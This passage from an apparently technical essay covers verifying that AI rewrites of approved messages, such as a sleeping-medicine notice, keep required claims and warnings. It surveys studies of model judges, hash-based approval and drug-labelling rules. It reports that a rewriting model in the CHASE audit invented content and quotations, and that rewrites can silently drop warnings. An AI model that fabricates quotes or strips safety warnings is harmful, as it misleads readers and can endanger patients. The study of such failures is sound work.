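A program can also break each text into separate claims and look for each claim in the other text. The draft says that the product is a medicine, that it can help, that it helps some adults, and that nobody should take it with alcohol. The nightcap version keeps none of these claims in full. The program would also find that nothing in the draft supports the rewrite's promise of sound sleep.

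Language models are bad at spotting omissions, so giving one both texts and asking whether anything is missing would be simpler but unreliable. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested this on notes of medical consultations in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. They made pairs of notes that were identical except that one had a fact added, altered or removed. A model judge read the consultation transcript and scored each note. Across eight judge designs, the flawed note got the lower score 79 to 94 per cent of the time when a fact had been added or altered, but only 50 to 63 per cent when one was missing.

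Their explanation is that a missing fact leaves no words for the judge to examine. They got better results by having a model first list the facts in the transcript, then look for each one in the note. Running these as separate steps caught 24.6 per cent of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7 per cent of the complete ones. A single prompt with the same procedure caught 36.9 per cent and wrongly flagged 6.2 per cent. Both methods still missed most omissions, especially when a fact missing from one part of the note was mentioned in another.

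Models can still miss deleted text when they have the original to compare against. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tests whether models can identify the lines deleted from a document when given both the original and the shortened copy. According to Fox and colleagues, scores on this benchmark were on average 56.9 per cent lower for deletions than for insertions. An ordinary file-comparison program would find every deleted line, but it is no help once a rewriter has reworded the rest.

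Checking a rewrite against a list of facts should be easier in a pipeline with short, approved templates than in a clinic. The list comes from two sentences instead of a whole consultation, and the person who approves the template can write that list once for all later rewrites.

### A judge with a list of what must stay

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, used such a list to check paraphrases of ProtectionBench, their set of 285 questions. Each question asks which of two things to deal with first, for example, when it starts to rain, a watercolour painting or a dog in a waterproof coat. They were testing whether rewording changed models' answers, so the facts had to stay the same.

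Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote each question under instructions that listed what to keep: the person or animal, the object, the setting, their physical states, the event, every number, the exposure time, both options in their original order, and which one has to wait. The instructions also banned new hazards, moral rules and third options. Two other models then compared each rewrite with its original, without seeing each other's verdicts. Each gave separate answers on whether the meaning was the same, whether the rewrite kept the constraints, whether the English was natural, and whether the wording had really changed. If any answer from either model was no, Li and colleagues discarded the rewrite without trying to repair it.

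This left 262 rewrites, or 92 per cent. Some of the 23 removed may have been clumsy or too close to the original, so the other 8 per cent isn't a measure of how often the meaning changed. The researchers read 50 of the paraphrases and found no changes of meaning, but with a sample of that size, the true share with changed meaning could still be nearly 6 per cent.

For the sleeping medicine, the list might have three points: the rewrite calls it a medicine, says it can help some adults without promising anything, and orders readers not to take it with alcohol. A judge that answered each point correctly would pass the night-owl version and reject the other three. As with a protected span, the designer should also check whether the surrounding text undercuts the warning.

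The judge also needs to know what the rewriter was supposed to change. Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025), in *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics*, conclude that measures of preserved content must account for the requested change of style. Without that information, a judge can't tell whether "Hello, night owl!" is an unwanted addition or something the designer asked for.

Lee, Li and Ouyang (2025), in *Multi-round, Chain-of-thought Post-editing for Unfaithful Summaries*, compared several automatic measures with human ratings of how faithful news summaries were. A correlation of 1 would be perfect agreement in ranking and spacing, and 0 would be no relationship:

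| Measure | Longer summaries (CNN/Daily Mail) | One-sentence summaries (XSum) |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap (ROUGE-1) | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Embeddings (BERTScore) | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Entailment (FactCC) | 0.49 | 0.07 |
| Questions and answers (QAFactEval) | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Model judge (Llama 3.3 70B) | 0.66 | 0.47 |

QAFactEval generates questions from the summary and tests whether the article gives the same answers, which is close to checking claims one at a time. The ranking of the methods fits the other evidence, but summaries are supposed to leave things out, so these ratings are little evidence of how well the methods would detect a lost warning.

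### Two audits of real rewrites

In *CHASE* (2026), Gao, Su and colleagues simulated website owners who keep rewriting their pages to rank higher in AI search. GPT-5.4-mini did the rewriting, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 later compared 3,472 of the rewrites with the versions they came from. Claude passed 93.0 per cent of them, and found invented content in 3.4 per cent, lost citations in 2.3 per cent and lost quotations in 2.1 per cent.

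The instructions may have caused some of the invented material. The prompt prohibited inventing facts or quotations, but when quotations seemed to help a page's ranking, it also included an instruction to add quotations from experts. A rewriter with no real quotations available could not follow both instructions.

The 93 per cent figure probably overstates how faithful the rewrites were. The audit looked for lost citations and quotations but not for lost warnings or qualifications, and Gao and colleagues don't report any human check of its verdicts. The audit also compared each rewrite with the version just before it, which might itself have been a rewrite. If each rewrite had an independent 7 per cent chance of introducing a fault, a page rewritten five times would have about a 30 per cent chance of at least one. An operator who rewrites in stages should therefore compare the last version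 with the approved draft.

An automatic score can also make rewrites look worse than they are. Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, had DeepSeek-V3.2 rewrite 50 celebrity stories as hard news. The rewrites were 40 per cent shorter and kept, on average, only 52 per cent of the named entities, such as people and places. But in a manual review of ten rewrites, nine had kept the key facts well enough for the experiment.

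The two results are compatible, because a celebrity story can lose many passing mentions without losing its main point. Ten articles is also a small sample, and the true share that kept the key facts could be as low as about 56 per cent. The score for names would be useless for the sleeping medicine draft, which contains no names. A measure has to count the things that matter in each text, which is another reason to have the approver write the list.

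### Approving one exact text

An operator can avoid judging similarity by approving one exact text. The cryptographic hash function SHA-256, for example, turns a text of any length into a string of 256 bits, called a hash. The same text always produces the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different texts that produce the same one. When someone approves a text, the system stores its hash. Just before sending a message, the system calculates the message's hash and sends the message only if that hash matches the stored one. Any edit therefore voids the approval, whether it changes "not" to "now" or only adds a comma.

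Comparing hashes detects any change to the text and takes almost no compute. But it also voids the approval of every rewrite, good or bad, so the operator has to produce the rewrites in advance and have someone approve each one. With 200 templates, five personas and four languages, that is 4,000 texts, or about 133 hours of work at two minutes each. The assistant also can't adapt its wording to the conversation. A compromise is to hash only a protected span and use a looser comparison for the rest.

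Even a trivial change, such as another program converting straight quotation marks to curly ones, stops the hash from matching. The operator can avoid this by converting the text to a standard form before approval, as long as the system sends that same form. A customer's name has to go into a slot outside the hashed text, and the system needs a separate check on what fills it.

The record should also include the product, the language and the version of the safety policy, because a text approved for one medicine may be dangerous for another. The approver should sign the record digitally, because otherwise an attacker who can replace both the text and the stored hash could make an unapproved text pass the comparison.

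### Rules on edited texts

Rules on advertising and medicines already deal with changes to approved wording. The Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry's code of practice is similar to the hash in that it requires a company to certify promotional material in its final form, with no amendments afterwards. The company must certify the material again at least every two years if it stays in use.

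Under section 314.70 of the US food and drug regulations, how a manufacturer can change a prescription drug label depends on what the edit does. The manufacturer generally needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration before it distributes a reworded label. But if new information justifies adding or strengthening a warning, the manufacturer can file the change and start using it before approval. It can report minor editorial changes in an annual report.

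A pipeline could copy this asymmetry by letting small editorial changes through, accepting stronger warnings provisionally, and holding any edit that weakens a warning or strengthens a promise until a person has read it. It would hold the nightcap version, which does both. But the pipeline needs a reliable comparison to sort edits this way.

Under British rules on financial promotions, a business that isn't authorised generally needs an authorised firm to approve its advertisements, and that firm has to withdraw its approval if it learns that an advertisement no longer complies. This can happen even if the advertisement hasn't changed, for example because the interest rate it quotes is out of date. A hash would still match, so an approval also needs an expiry date or some way to cancel it.

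### When the draft was wrong

A comparison treats the draft as correct, so it can't make up for the upstream check's misses. Suppose that in the invented example of 100,000 drafts, a comparison catches 80 per cent of the harm that the rewriter introduces, which is optimistic if much of it consists of missing warnings, and the system blocks whatever it catches:

| Checks after the rewrite | New harm left | Harm from the draft left | Total |
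|---|---|---|---|
| None | 291 | 180 | 471 |
| Comparison | 58 | 180 | 238 |
| Re-check | 29 | 144 | 173 |
| Both, if their misses are independent | 6 | 144 | 150 |

With both checks in place, 96 per cent of the remaining harm was already in the drafts, so improving the comparison could remove at most six more harmful messages.

Comparing the rewrite with the approved draft can preserve an error in the draft. Suppose the draft says to take 50 milligrams when the right dose is 5. A faithful rewrite repeats the error and passes every test in this section. If the rewriter corrects the dose, the comparison flags the change, and a system that falls back on the approved draft sends out the wrong dose. Whoever reviews flagged rewrites should therefore check the disputed claim against the medicine's official label, since the draft may be wrong.
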